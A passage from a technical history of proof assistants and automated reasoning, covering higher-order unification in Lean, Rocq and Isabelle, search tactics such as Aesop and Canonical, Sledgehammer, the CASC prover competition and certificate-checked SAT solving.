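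The HOL family of proof assistants avoids this risk. Mike Gordon, who had worked on Edinburgh LCF, built HOL for verifying hardware on top of Cambridge LCF, which Paulson says was also the basis of Huet's early experiments towards Coq. HOL's kernel contains only simple inference rules. The University of Cambridge's *Publications on LCF and HOL* explains that complicated proof procedures must convert their proofs into basic inferences for a small trusted kernel to check, which greatly reduces the risk of soundness errors. In the P and Q example, a HOL tactic could use any unifier to find b. The kernel would then receive b and check only that P b ∧ Q b is a theorem and that ∃x. P x ∧ Q x follows from it, so a faulty unifier could make the proof fail but could not produce a false theorem.

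Paulson agrees with the principle of a protected kernel and jokes about tools in which users prove a falsehood every few months. He includes the unifier in the kernel because it allows a rule to be a template that the system can print, classify and use in both directions. A derived rule then runs as fast as a basic one, however long its proof was, and users can state the rules of a different logic without programming a function and a tactic for each rule.

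The recorded errors give little support to the fear about unification. The inconsistencies in Isabelle that Paulson and colleagues report came from circular definitions that the system failed to reject. An early version of HOL also accepted definitions that led to contradictions, despite its smaller kernel. The argument for HOL's smaller kernel does not depend on past errors, though, because a smaller kernel leaves less code to trust.

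## 2000–2026: Narrower unification and explicit search trees in Rocq, Lean and Isabelle

Rocq and Lean, like HOL, keep the unifier outside the kernel, so wrong guesses during unification don't endanger soundness. Both systems rely heavily on such guesses because they need higher-order unification even to interpret what a user has written.

### Why nearly every line needs unification

Most Isabelle users work with simple types such as "list of numbers". Rocq and Lean have dependent types, which can depend on values. For example, `Vec α n` is the type of lists with exactly n elements of type α. Checking a type may therefore involve computation. A function that takes a `Vec Nat 4` should also accept a list of type `Vec Nat (2 + 2)`, and Lean computes 2 + 2 to check that the two types are equal.

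Users also omit much of a formal term. De Moura, Avigad and colleagues (2015), in *Elaboration in Dependent Type Theory*, give the example of `append`, which joins two lists. Its first argument is the type of the lists' elements, but users write only `append l₁ l₂`, and Lean turns this into `append ?A l₁ l₂`. If l₁ has type `list T`, matching `list ?A` with `list T` gives ?A := T.

First-order unification is enough for that, but not for a pair in which the type of the second component depends on the first. Suppose a user writes ⟨3, v⟩, where v has type `Vec Nat 3`. Lean has to find a function from numbers to types that solves this equation:

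```
?B 3 = Vec Nat 3
```

The user may mean λn. Vec Nat n, which pairs a number with a list of that length. But λn. Vec Nat 3, which pairs any number with a list of length 3, is also a solution. Induction and replacing equals by equals raise the same problem, as they do in Isabelle.

The unifier must also decide when to replace a name with its definition, which is called unfolding. If a library defines x − y as x + (−y), a user can apply the commutativity of addition to x − y and get −y + x only if the unifier unfolds the subtraction. Unfolding everything is far too slow, so Lean lets library authors mark definitions as reducible, semireducible (the default) or irreducible. During unification, the 2015 version could always unfold a reducible definition and never unfolded an irreducible one. It unfolded a semireducible definition only if this did not add another choice to the search. The kernel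 ignored these marks.

### Lean's 2015 elaborator

A single definition or theorem could produce hundreds of constraints that mixed all these problems. Some were equations, and others were choices from a list, such as whether a particular `++` joins lists or tuples. Lean immediately solved pattern equations, which have a single most general answer. It queued the other constraints with the easier kinds first, since each solution might simplify the rest. Equations with an unknown function on both sides came last, and Lean could leave them unsolved.

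For the harder equations, Lean used a variant of Huet's procedure, but its search was deliberately incomplete. Lean never tried functions defined by recursion or by cases, because there were too many of them. It therefore missed the solution to ?m 0 = true and ?m 1 = false that tests whether its argument is 0. It also stopped after a fixed number of steps.

Ordinary backtracking returns to the most recent choice, which may have nothing to do with the failure. Lean avoided this by giving each choice a label and recording, for every equation, the labels of the choices it depended on:

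```
choice 1    ++ joins lists
choice 2    ⁻¹ is the inverse in a group
choice 3    replace both occurrences of a
conflict    list A = tuple A n       depends on choice 1 only
```

A Prolog-style search would first try the other options for choice 3, then those for choice 2, and run into the same conflict every time. Lean instead used non-chronological backtracking, discarding both choices and returning directly to choice 1, where it made `++` join tuples. With ten irrelevant choices of two options each, this avoids up to 1,024 repetitions of the same failure.

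Lean's elaborator was fast enough for daily use. Lean compiled its standard library of 41,700 lines in 71 seconds, although much of that speed came from a simple improvement in the handling of bound variables. Substitution skipped every part of a term that did not contain the variable being replaced. Without this and a similar shortcut, compilation took 2,190 seconds.

Lean's developers also found that they could remove parts of the search without breaking many proofs. An earlier version tried each possible form of an unknown value when a recursive function could not compute without it. When the developers dropped this, only three theorems in the library broke, and they repaired them by supplying some omitted arguments. A larger problem was that the elaborator could spend a very long time searching when the user had made a mistake. People writing proofs make mistakes all the time, so how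 quickly a unifier fails matters as much to them as how often it succeeds.

### Patterns and approximations in Lean 4

Lean 4, the current version, solves patterns exactly and uses a few named approximations for other equations. It returns at most one answer and does not enumerate the alternatives.

Its definition of a pattern is Miller's with an addition. Every metavariable has a context, the list of local variables that its value may mention. Lean's documentation for the unifier requires the arguments of ?m to be distinct variables that are not in this context. To see why, suppose that a is in the context of ?m, and consider these equations:

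```
?m a = a
?m b = a
```

The first equation has two solutions, λx. x and λx. a, since ?m can either return its argument, which is a, or ignore the argument and return a directly. Only λx. a solves the second equation. A unifier that commits to λx. x for the first equation will therefore fail on the second.

Four approximations cover many equations that are not patterns:

- The first-order approximation matches the last arguments on both sides with each other, then matches what is left.
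- The context approximation deals with an unknown on the right-hand side that may use variables ?m may not. It replaces that unknown with a new one that has a smaller context.
- The constant approximation makes ?m ignore its arguments.
- The quasi-pattern approximation treats an equation as a pattern even if some arguments are already in the context of ?m.

The equation F 3 = 3 + 3, for which Huet's procedure finds four answers, shows the difference. In Lean it becomes ?m 3 = 3 + 3. It is not a pattern, since 3 is not a variable, so Lean uses the first-order approximation. Functions take their arguments one at a time, so 3 + 3 is the function "3 +" applied to 3:

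```
?m 3 = (3 +) 3
3 = 3              the last arguments agree
?m := λx. 3 + x    what is left
```

Lean stops there and does not consider λx. x + x, which Paulson thought the most natural answer, or the other two. If this equation came from using k = 3 to change the goal even (3 + 3), the new goal would be even (3 + k). The result also depends on the position of the 3. For ?m 3 = 3 + 4, the first-order approximation compares 3 with 4 and fails, although λx. x + 4 is a solution. Users seldom notice because Lean's rewriting tactic `rw` constructs the function itself, by replacing every occurrence of the term being rewritten, rather than leaving the choice to the unifier.

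The constant approximation can do harm if Lean uses it too freely. Suppose a user writes `pure (x > 0)`, a program that returns x > 0, where Lean expects a program of type `IO Bool`, which returns true or false. Since x > 0 is a statement, of type `Prop`, the equation is ?m Prop = IO Bool. Setting ?m to λ_. IO Bool solves it, but then Lean never inserts the needed conversion from a statement to true or false. Unless a setting forces the approximation, Lean uses it only for arguments that stand for a possible dependency, where ignoring the argument just means that there is no dependency.

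Lean used to apply the quasi-pattern approximation during elaboration but Lean's developers switched it off, and their documentation gives the example that persuaded them. `StateT σ Id α` is the type of programs that can read and change a stored value of type σ and that return a result of type α. The program `get` returns the stored value itself, so its type is `StateT σ Id σ`. To use `get` inside a larger program, Lean had to solve ?m σ = StateT σ Id σ. Each σ on the right can come from the argument of ?m or from its context, which again gives four answers:

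```
λα. StateT α Id α      quasi-pattern approximation
λα. StateT σ Id α      first-order approximation
λα. StateT α Id σ
λα. StateT σ Id σ
```

The second is intended, because the result's type should be able to vary while the stored value's type stays the same. The quasi-pattern approximation produced the first, which ties the two types together. Lean still needs this approximation for some expressions that define a value by cases.

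The developers decided what to keep partly based on how often it was used. Lean 3 had a similar approximation for repeated variables, as in ?m x x = t. They dropped it because it complicated the code and neither Lean 3's standard library nor its mathematical library, Mathlib, ever used it.

### Unfolding in 2026

Lean now has finer levels for unfolding, called transparency levels. The tactic `rfl` proves equations by computation and unfolds ordinary definitions. In Lean 4.31.0 (2026), for example, if a definition sets x to 5, `rfl` proves x = 5. The simplifier `simp` makes no progress because it works at a stricter level, where x stays folded. If the user marks x as reducible, `simp` also succeeds.

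When `simp` or `rw` applied a lemma, Lean used to compare the explicit arguments at the strict level but unfold ordinary definitions to make the implicit ones match. It did this because users do not see implicit arguments, so a failure there is hard to understand. But these tactics try many lemmas, and most attempts fail. Each failed attempt could involve a lot of useless unfolding, which eventually slowed down Mathlib.

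By default, Lean now compares most implicit arguments at the same strict level as explicit ones. It compares arguments found by type-class search at an intermediate level, where it also unfolds definitions that their authors have marked for this purpose. Version 4.31.0, released in June 2026, included a large effort to apply the levels consistently. According to the release notes, some proofs may break, and users can respond by marking the relevant definitions or restoring the old behaviour for a single theorem. Library authors have more work to do, but a lemma is now less likely to match because of an unintended unfolding.

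### Rocq's heuristics

Rocq's unifier also accumulated heuristics. In *A Comprehensible Guide to a New Unifier for CIC*, Ziliani and Sozeau (2016) complained that the existing unifier had no specification and that users could hardly predict its answers or running time. They wrote a replacement, UniCoq, to find out which heuristics the system, then called Coq, needed.

Computation gives even a simple equation between lists several answers. Here `::` puts an element in front of a list and `++` joins two lists:

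```
(y₁ :: ?z₂) ++ ?z₃ = [y₁] ++ [y₂]
```

Matching the two sides piece by piece gives ?z₂ := [] and ?z₃ := [y₂]. But ?z₂ := [y₂] and ?z₃ := [] also work, because both sides then compute to [y₁, y₂]. Neither answer is more general. Agda, a related proof assistant that accepts only most general answers, rejects the line and makes the user supply the missing values. Rocq takes the first answer, which is almost certainly what the user meant.

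If this first-order comparison fails, Rocq backtracks, unfolds or computes something on one side, and compares again. Unfolding or computing too much can make the equation unsolvable. If Rocq computed both sides of the example, it would get y₁ :: (?z₂ ++ ?z₃) = [y₁, y₂], which leaves ?z₂ ++ ?z₃ = [y₂], whose two sides have no common structure to match. UniCoq therefore delays unfolding and, when both sides have a definition at the head, checks which one it can unfold without getting stuck. Its rule for an unknown function with ordinary arguments is the same as Lean's first-order approximation, so it would also solve ?m 3 = 3 + 3 with λx. 3 + x.

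When these fail, UniCoq uses a blunter rule that deletes the arguments of an unknown that are not distinct variables. Given ?T true = nat and ?T false = nat, for example, the rule treats ?T as independent of its argument and sets ?T to nat. Ziliani and Sozeau found that more than 300 lines of the Mathematical Components library needed this rule. Two thirds of those lines contained an "if ... then ... else" whose type could have depended on the condition but didn't.

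Ziliani and Sozeau left out postponement, a heuristic in which the unifier sets a difficult equation aside until it has more information. Suppose a user proves ∃x. x ≤ x by giving the number 0 and a proof of 0 ≤ 0. Rocq processes the proof first and gets the equation ?P 0 = (0 ≤ 0), which has four solutions. Rocq's own unifier postpones this equation until it has compared the result with the statement, which determines ?P. Ziliani and Sozeau objected that postponed equations pile up, make errors hard to trace and sometimes cause the unifier to waste time on a problem that has no solution. They preferred to process the statement first, so that the unifier receives the equations in a better order.

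To test UniCoq, they recompiled existing libraries and counted the lines they had to change:

| Library | Lines in total | Lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| *Certified Programming with Dependent Types* | 6,200 | 14 |
| Mathematical Components | almost 85,000 | under 30 |
| Lemma Overloading | not given | 1 |

Rocq's standard library also needed only a few extra type annotations. Reading the expected type first would have repaired eight of the 14 lines in the first row. The libraries were written for the old unifier and could have relied on postponement anywhere, so these numbers are strong evidence that they seldom needed it. The Mathematical Components library is the best test because it has its own tactics, which all call the unifier that UniCoq replaced. Most of Rocq's original tactics, such as `apply` and `rewrite`, used a second unifier that UniCoq did not replace.

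### Type classes as Prolog programs

Mathematicians write * for the multiplication of numbers, matrices and elements of any group, and expect the reader to know which multiplication they mean. Lean resolves this ambiguity with type classes. A type class describes a structure that a type may have, such as a multiplication, and an instance provides that structure for a particular type. When a user writes s * t for two natural numbers, Lean creates a metavariable of type `has_mul nat` and searches the list of instances for a value to assign to it.

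Instances can have conditions. Every semigroup has a multiplication, for instance, and every monoid is a semigroup. In Prolog notation, with a condition for pairs as well:

```
mul(A) :- semigroup(A).
semigroup(A) :- monoid(A).
monoid(nat).
monoid(pair(A, B)) :- monoid(A), monoid(B).
```

To find `mul(pair(nat, nat))`, the search works backwards through the first two rules to `monoid(pair(nat, nat))`, then looks for `monoid(nat)` twice. De Moura and colleagues describe their procedure as essentially a simple interpreter for λProlog. Unlike the answer to the earlier question about Ann's ancestors, the answer here is a piece of program or proof, in this case the multiplication of pairs.

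The same search can prove theorems. One of Lean's classes contains the statements that a program can decide. Lean combines instances for numbers, for "and", "or" and "not", and for "every x below n" into a program that decides whether every x < 10 satisfies x ≠ 10 and x < 12. It then runs the program, which checks the ten cases and produces a proof. Rocq's unifier has a related mechanism called canonical structures. In an example from Ziliani and Sozeau, the unifier uses this mechanism to search a list for an element and build a proof that the element is there.

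This search also inherits Prolog's weaknesses. If two instances depend on each other, a depth-first search may loop. It may also repeat the same work many times, because algebraic structures overlap. A commutative group is both a group and a commutative monoid, and each of these is a monoid. A failed search for a monoid therefore looks for a commutative group twice. These four classes form a diamond, and a chain of 20 such diamonds has only 61 classes but 2²⁰ paths, more than a million.

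In 2020 Daniel Selsam, Sebastian Ullrich and Leonardo de Moura introduced a procedure for Lean 4 that solves both problems with tabling, a technique from logic programming. The procedure keeps a table of all the subgoals it has met. When a subgoal comes up again, it reuses the answers already in the table and passes any later answers to every place that needs them. In the chain of diamonds, it searches for each of the 61 classes once. In a circle of instances, the second request for the same class waits for answers from the first, so the search does not loop.

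### Aesop's search tree

Lean's type-class search finds structures. For ordinary proofs, *Aesop* (Limperg and From, 2023) presents a tactic that searches with safe and unsafe rules chosen by the user, much like Isabelle's classical reasoner. The tactic simplifies the goal before trying either kind of rule.

Unlike the older Isabelle tactics, Aesop stores its whole search as a tree, in which goals alternate with rule applications. A rule application succeeds only when all its subgoals are proved, and a goal is proved as soon as one rule application below it succeeds.

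Each unsafe rule has a success probability, which the user estimates. Limperg and From found a rough scale sufficient in practice: 1, 25, 50, 75 or 99 per cent. The original goal has priority 100 per cent, and a subgoal's priority is that of its parent multiplied by the rule's probability. Aesop always continues with the goal of highest priority. Suppose the goal is A ∨ B, the assumptions are B and C → A ∨ B, and the user has added a lemma D → C with a probability of 25 per cent:

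```
A ∨ B                      100%
├─ use C → A ∨ B  (75%)    C     75%
│  └─ lemma D → C  (25%)   D     18.75%    never reached
├─ prove the left side  (50%)    A     50%     stuck
└─ prove the right side  (50%)   B     50%     an assumption
```

A depth-first search that began with the most promising rule would have gone on to D and whatever lies below it. Aesop turns to A and B first because 50 is more than 18.75. (With its usual settings, Aesop would close this goal without any search, since its simplifier replaces B with "true".)

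Limperg and From chose this scheme so that users could predict what Aesop will do. If Aesop fails, it reports the goals left after all the safe steps. A user can finish these by hand and then add the missing steps as rules. Aesop can still surprise users, though. Splitting P ∧ Q into P and Q looks safe, but if the only relevant rule proves P ∧ Q as a whole, Aesop splits the goal before trying that rule.

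Lean's limits on unfolding also affect which rules Aesop tries. To avoid running hundreds of rules on every goal, Aesop uses an index to find those whose conclusions might match. The index unfolds only reducible definitions, and `++` is not one of them. Aesop therefore never tries a rule that proves `a :: as = b :: bs` on the goal `[a] ++ as = [b] ++ bs`, even though the rule could prove it.

### Metavariables in a best-first search

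A depth-first search can remove the value of the metavariable ?x when it backtracks. A best-first search keeps many branches open, and these may need different values for ?x.

Take the earlier goal ∃x. P x ∧ Q x with the facts P a, P b and Q b. After introducing ?x and splitting the "and", Aesop has the goals P ?x and Q ?x. Solving the first with P a sets ?x to a, but this must not change the second goal for good, since b may be the right value. Aesop therefore adds a copy of the second goal, with the value filled in, below the rule that chose the value:

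```
P ?x
├─ use P a    ?x := a    copy: Q a    stuck
└─ use P b    ?x := b    copy: Q b    an assumption
Q ?x
```

The second branch completes the proof. Aesop does not have to prove the original Q ?x separately, because any proof of P ?x includes a proof of the matching copy. If it had started with Q ?x, it would have set ?x to b and added a copy of P b. Isabelle handles the same example by moving to the next complete proof state in a lazy list, whereas Aesop can leave both branches open and work on them in any order.

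Limperg and From conjecture that the method loses no proofs that the rules allow, as long as the search eventually reaches every goal. The method assumes that a rule never makes a metavariable disappear without giving it a value. Otherwise, the proof of one goal might not include a proof of the other. The method also produces a larger tree, because goals that share a metavariable may be copied many times.

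### Zippy in Isabelle

Isabelle's most popular general tactic, `auto`, searches depth-first through recursive function calls and does not keep such a tree, so when it fails, there is no record of what it tried. Kappelmann (2025) argues in *Zippy* that people need this record to find missing lemmas and loops, and that other programs could use it, for instance to train a neural network to choose better steps.

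He also thinks existing tools are too hard to extend. Rocq's search tactic `sauto` has 35 built-in options, and Aesop stores 19 pieces of information for each goal and 12 for each rule. Anyone who wants to store something else, such as statistics about each branch, has to change the tool's source code.

Zippy is a framework for building search tactics in Isabelle that leaves the shape of the tree, the information in it and the search strategy to the programmer. The name comes from zippers, a way to move around in a data structure and change it at one point. A zipper for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 that points at 2 stores the 2, the elements to its left and those to its right:

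```
pointing at 2:   2    left: [1]       right: [3, 4]
move right:      3    left: [2, 1]    right: [4]
```

The left part is in reverse order, so each move only takes one element from the front of a list and puts another at the front of a second list. Zippers for trees can also move up and down. Kappelmann combines zippers for goals and for rule applications, so that a program can move from a goal to the rules tried on it, and from there to their subgoals. He demonstrates the framework by building an Aesop-style best-first search from ordinary Isabelle tactics.

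### Canonical and the return of full higher-order search

All the Lean and Rocq tools above avoid searching for functions where they can. Norman and Avigad (2025), in *Canonical for Automated Theorem Proving in Lean*, went the other way. They point out that systems restricted to patterns cannot in general find an induction predicate. (They also write that no theorem prover uses Huet's procedure, which overlooks Isabelle.)

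Canonical searches directly for a term of a given type. Since proofs in Lean are terms too, the same search finds proofs, functions and examples. It starts with a single metavariable and repeatedly chooses the head symbol for one of them:

```
?A
f ?B ?C                   ?A := f ?B ?C
f ?B (g (λx. λy. ?D))     ?C := g (λx. λy. ?D)
f a (g (λx. λy. ?D))      ?B := a
f a (g (λx. λy. x))       ?D := x
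```

Each step resembles a guess in Huet's procedure. After every step, Canonical checks whether the types can still match. If they can't, it backtracks and tries another head. It doesn't need to try other orders of filling the metavariables, because every order can lead to the same term. It often fills later arguments first, since they may determine earlier ones, just as the proof h determined the middle expression ?b in the three-line proof.

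Finding a mismatch early is hard when a term still has holes. In the equation (λx. f ?X) a = b, the program cannot finish substituting a for x, because ?X might later be filled with a term that contains x. But the left side will start with f whatever ?X turns out to be, so the equation cannot be solved. Canonical detects this by keeping the substitution next to the term and carrying it out only as far as necessary.

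One of Canonical's examples is Cantor's theorem, which states that no function f from a set to its subsets reaches every subset. The standard proof considers the set of all a that are not in f a. Given two simple lemmas, Canonical constructs this set and completes the proof within a second. It can also write a function that joins two lists of types `Vec α n` and `Vec α m` given only the function's type, because the required length rules out most wrong programs.

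Norman and Avigad tested Canonical on the Natural Number Game, a tutorial in which beginners prove basic facts about arithmetic. It solved 84 per cent of the problems in a total of 51 seconds, more than any other Lean tactic at the time. It had no built-in knowledge of numbers, equality, "and" or "or", and worked only from their definitions. The proofs are short and often need induction, so the test favours a program that can find induction predicates and is weak evidence about long proofs. Users also have to name the lemmas that Canonical may need, as in the proof of Cantor's theorem, and it did not yet handle all of Lean's types.

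*Implementing Dependent Type Theory Inhabitation and Unification* (Norman and Avigad, 2026) presents a simplified version in 185 lines of Lean. When its type checker meets a metavariable without a value, it stores the rest of its work as a constraint on that metavariable and resumes when the search supplies a value. Checking a term, solving an equation and searching for a proof therefore all use the same code. The program is sound and complete for its version of dependent type theory, but finding a proof can take a long time. It searches depth-first within a budget and, if it finds nothing, triples the budget and starts again, so it runs forever if the statement has no proof.

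## 2000–2026: Automatic provers and solvers called from inside proof assistants

By the early 2000s, resolution provers such as Vampire and E could find proofs far beyond the reach of Isabelle's classical reasoner. Paulson and colleagues connected Isabelle to these provers through a tool called Sledgehammer. They wanted it to start at the click of a mouse, pick relevant facts from thousands in the library, and return proofs that Isabelle could check without trusting the external prover. Other proof assistants have since acquired similar tools, which Blanchette, Kaliszyk and colleagues call hammers in *Hammering towards QED*.

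### One Sledgehammer call

Suppose an Isabelle user wants to prove this statement about natural numbers:

```
0 < i → x ≤ xⁱ
```

The example comes from *Exploiting Instantiations from Paramodulation Proofs in Isabelle/HOL* (Bartl, Blanchette and Nipkow, 2025), which also describes the stages of a call.

Sledgehammer first selects a few hundred facts that may be relevant, using two filters that it can combine. One selects facts that share symbols with the goal. The other, MaSh, learns from existing proofs which facts people tend to use for which kinds of goals. MaSh dates from 2013 and uses simple statistics, so Isabelle's proof search used machine learning well before it used language models.

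Next, Sledgehammer translates the goal and the facts into the logic of each external prover. First-order provers accept neither functions as arguments nor λ-terms, so the translation has to encode both. For example, it writes `map f xs` as `app(app(map, f), xs)`, where `app` is an ordinary two-place function. It can replace `λx. 0` with `K 0` and add the equation `K a b = a`. It also has to encode types, since many of these provers have none or only simple ones.

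Sledgehammer then runs several provers at once. Some, such as E and Vampire, use methods descended from resolution. Others, such as cvc5, Z3 and veriT, are SMT solvers, which combine a solver for propositional logic with procedures for arithmetic and other theories. In the example, veriT finds a proof that uses five facts. When a prover succeeds, Sledgehammer reruns it with fewer and fewer facts to find out which ones are unnecessary.

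The last stage is to rebuild the proof in Isabelle. Sledgehammer usually keeps only the list of facts from the external proof and gives it to `metis`, a small first-order prover inside Isabelle, which searches for its own proof and then repeats each step through the kernel. `metis` is much weaker than Vampire, but searching with five facts is far easier than searching with five hundred. Here it needs 82 milliseconds. Sledgehammer also tries other tactics and offers the user the fastest one that works, as a single line to insert into the proof.

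### Returning the values of the variables

A list of facts does not tell the user why the goal follows from them. Since 2025 Isabelle can also report which values the proof gave to the variables in each fact. `metis` records every substitution it makes, and the new code combines them. In a proof that 1 < Suc (Suc x), where Suc n is the number after n, one of the facts is m < n → Suc m < Suc n:

```
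m := 0,  n := y           one step of the proof
y := Suc x                a later step
m := 0,  n := Suc x       the combined values
```

For x ≤ xⁱ, the values show that two facts are enough:

```
¬(x ≤ 0) ↔ Suc 0 ≤ x
1 ≤ x → 0 < i → x ≤ xⁱ
```

A person would argue that either x is 0 and the claim is trivial, or x is at least 1 and the second fact applies. Given these two instances, Isabelle's tactic `auto` proves the goal in 7 milliseconds. It fails when given the general facts, because it does not find the values to substitute into them.

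The values can also speed up proofs that would otherwise be too slow. Sledgehammer normally gives `metis` one second, since Isabelle will repeat the call every time it processes the file. In a theorem about midpoints in geometry, `metis` exceeded this limit with the four facts that cvc5 had used, but needed only 50 milliseconds once the variables had values. To find the values, Sledgehammer allows `metis` five seconds for a first attempt.

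### How often it succeeds

Bartl and colleagues ran Sledgehammer on 5,000 goals from the Archive of Formal Proofs, a large collection of Isabelle proofs, using versions of Isabelle and the archive from October 2024. E, Vampire and Zipperposition found proofs for 3,373 goals, or 67 per cent. Isabelle rebuilt 3,209 of these proofs, covering 64 per cent of the 5,000 goals. Of the rebuilt proofs, 44 depended on the values of the variables. When Sledgehammer always used these values, the average `metis` call became 38 per cent faster.

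The test left out SMT solvers and allowed only `metis` to rebuild one-line proofs, so results with the usual settings should be somewhat better. In a 2010 study described in *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013), Sledgehammer proved 48 per cent of 1,240 goals with three provers running for two minutes each. The two tests used different goals, so the increase does not measure progress exactly. *QED at Large* (2020) reports success rates of 44.5 per cent for Coq's standard library and 40 per cent for tests in HOL Light.

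These rates all come from finished proofs, in which someone had already found the right definitions and broken the theorem into manageable steps. *QED at Large* warns that success on such goals is a weaker guide to projects in progress, where people are still reformulating what they want to prove. Sledgehammer is most useful for the small steps that remain after a person has planned a proof. A program can also do the planning. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a neural search that passes its most promising unfinished goals to Sledgehammer.

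### Higher-order unification in automatic provers

Encoding functions as first-order terms obscures their structure. If λx. 0 becomes K 0, the prover has to use the equation for K to do what beta-reduction does in one step. In the 2010s and 2020s, several groups therefore built automatic provers that work directly with λ-terms.

Most leading first-order provers use superposition, a refinement of resolution for equations. It replaces terms with equal ones, using an ordering that largely prevents it from replacing simpler terms with more complicated ones. Bentkamp, Blanchette and colleagues extended superposition to higher-order logic while keeping its behavior on first-order problems much the same. The provers E and Zipperposition implement the extended method.

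Huet's procedure leaves equations unsolved when both sides have an unknown function at the head, but the new provers need the actual solutions. An older procedure by Jensen and Pietrzykowski lists them, but it repeats a lot of work and runs forever on some plainly unsolvable equations, such as X = f X.

Vukmirović, Bentkamp and Nummelin (2020), in *Efficient Full Higher-Order Unification*, combined the two. When only one side has an unknown head, their procedure uses Huet's imitation and projection. When both sides do, it has additional guesses. One of them makes an unknown function ignore some of its arguments. Another, identification, gives two unknown functions a common part. Here is how it treats an equation that Huet's procedure would leave unsolved, where a and b are constants:

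```
F a = G b

F := λx. H x (K x)
G := λy. H (L y) y

H a (K a) = H (L b) b       so  a = L b  and  K a = b
L := λy. a,  K := λx. b

F := λx. H x b
G := λy. H a y              both sides become H a b
```

The new unknown H can be any function of two arguments, so this one answer covers every solution in which F and G combine a and b. Huet's placeholder solution, in which both functions return the same fixed value, is the special case where H ignores its arguments. The procedure needs another kind of guess for functions that use an argument deep inside their result. That guess has infinitely many variants, so the search tree can branch without limit.

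To avoid unnecessary guesses, the procedure first checks whether the current equation belongs to a class that a faster algorithm can solve completely, such as first-order terms or Miller's patterns. X = f X is a first-order equation, so the procedure rejects it at once. Isabelle makes a similar check, but Vukmirović and colleagues apply theirs to every smaller equation that arises during the search. Their procedure also removes matching symbols only once. If both sides start with a hundred copies of f, the Jensen–Pietrzykowski procedure passes through all hundred again after every guess. In tests with Zipperposition, the new procedure clearly outperformed it.

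A prover cannot wait for the end of an infinite list of unifiers before it takes its next step. According to *Superposition with Lambdas* (2021), Zipperposition keeps a collection of possibly infinite sequences of future steps, takes a few from each, and works on the rest of the proof in between. Isabelle's lazy lists also produce unifiers on demand, but its depth-first search may stay on one list forever.

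### The CASC competition

Developers of automatic provers compare their programs every year at CASC, the CADE ATP System Competition. The organisers shuffle the formulas and swap the sides of equations so that no program benefits from how a problem is written. A program scores only if it also prints an acceptable proof or counterexample, according to Sutcliffe (2026) in *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)*.

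Twenty-three systems took part on 27 July 2026, and Vampire won all the divisions, as it had the year before. TU Wien Informatics' *World Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI* (2026), which comes from Vampire's own university, speaks of a wide margin. The 2025 scores, published by TPTP, the problem library behind the competition, show how the provers compare on higher-order problems and on problems that Sledgehammer generated:

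| Prover | Higher-order, solved of 500 | Sledgehammer, solved of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Vampire 4.9 | 455 | 441 |
| Vampire 5.0 | 449 | 434 |
| Zipperposition | 415 | did not take part |
| E | 395 | 429 |
| cvc5 | 296 | 294 |
| Leo-III | 242 | 38 |

On the Sledgehammer problems, E was almost level with Vampire but solved 36 that no other entrant did. This is why Sledgehammer runs several provers at once. (The comparison is a little unfair to Vampire, since a problem that both of its versions solved does not count as unique to either.)

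Much of the strength of these provers comes from trying many search orders. E's developers tested about 1,615 strategies and included 420. E classifies each problem by features such as the number of clauses, then runs a schedule of strategies that did well on similar problems. Vampire's 2026 version can also use a neural network to choose which clause to process next. Provers traditionally make this choice by the age and size of the waiting clauses. Vampire's developers trained several networks on the TPTP library for the competition. The inference rules stay the same, so the network affects only how soon the prover finds a proof.

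### How SAT solvers learn from conflicts

The Davis–Putnam–Logemann–Loveland procedure backtracks when its guesses lead to a conflict, but it forgets why they failed. Clause learning, which João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced in 1996, corrects this. Suppose a large formula contains these four clauses:

```
1.  ¬A ∨ ¬B ∨ C
2.  ¬A ∨ ¬B ∨ ¬C
3.  ¬A ∨ B ∨ C
4.  ¬A ∨ B ∨ ¬C
```

It also contains ten other letters, X₁ to X₁₀, which have nothing to do with B and C. The solver guesses that A is true, then X₁ to X₁₀, then B. Clause 1 now requires C, and clause 2 requires ¬C.

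Plain backtracking sets B to false, reaches a conflict involving clauses 3 and 4, and returns to X₁₀. It changes the value of X₁₀ and fails in the same two ways. It tries all 1,024 combinations of values for X₁ to X₁₀, with two conflicts each, before it reconsiders A.

A clause-learning solver asks which guesses caused the first conflict. Resolving clauses 1 and 2 removes C and gives the answer as a new clause:

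```
5.  ¬A ∨ ¬B        from 1 and 2
6.  ¬A             from 3, 4 and 5
```

Clause 5 contains none of the ten letters, so the solver discards its guesses for them and jumps back to A. With A true, clause 5 makes B false, and clauses 3 and 4 conflict. After two conflicts instead of 2,048, the solver learns clause 6, makes A false permanently and continues.

Lean's 2015 elaborator also jumped back over irrelevant choices. A SAT solver gains more from each failure because it keeps the learned clause, which can rule out other combinations much later in the search. Solvers also use recent conflicts to choose which letter to guess next, and they regularly restart the search but keep what they have learned. These techniques often let them solve formulas with millions of clauses, though they still fail on some small ones.

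### Checking a solver's answer in Lean

If a formula is satisfiable, the solver can give values for its letters, and anyone can check them quickly. An answer of "unsatisfiable" is harder to trust, since it means that the solver has ruled out every assignment. The learned clauses solve this problem too. Suppose the formula above also contains the clause A, as number 7. The solver can then print this certificate:

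```
5.  ¬A ∨ ¬B          use 1, 2
6.  ¬A               use 5, 3, 4
8.  empty clause     use 7, 6
```

To check line 6, a checker assumes that the clause is false, which makes A true. Clause 5 then makes B false, clause 3 makes C true, and clause 4 fails. The checker does not have to search, because the certificate lists the clauses it needs in order.

Lean's tactic `bv_decide` uses this method for statements about binary numbers of fixed length, which are common in proofs about programs and chips. An example is the statement that x + y equals (x XOR y) + 2 · (x AND y) for all 32-bit numbers x and y. There are 2⁶⁴ such pairs, too many to test. `bv_decide` negates the statement and turns it into a propositional formula with one variable for each bit, plus others for intermediate results. It then calls CaDiCaL, a SAT solver that comes with Lean. If CaDiCaL finds values that satisfy the formula,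 they are a counterexample to the statement. Otherwise CaDiCaL produces a certificate that no such values exist.

A checker written in Lean examines the certificate, and Lean's developers have proved that the checker accepts only certificates for formulas that are unsatisfiable. A bug in CaDiCaL therefore cannot produce a false theorem. But certificates can be long, so Lean runs the checker as compiled code instead of evaluating it step by step in the kernel. Users of `bv_decide` therefore have to trust Lean's compiler in addition to the kernel, which is all they have to trust for an ordinary proof.

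### `grind`

Lean's developers introduced another tactic, `grind`, in 2025. It takes ideas from SMT solvers but runs entirely inside Lean and produces ordinary proof terms for the kernel. Like resolution, it assumes that the goal is false and looks for a contradiction. Its parts share a store of known facts, which The Lean Language Reference compares to a whiteboard. The following example uses most of them:

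```
lemma     g (f x) = x, for every x
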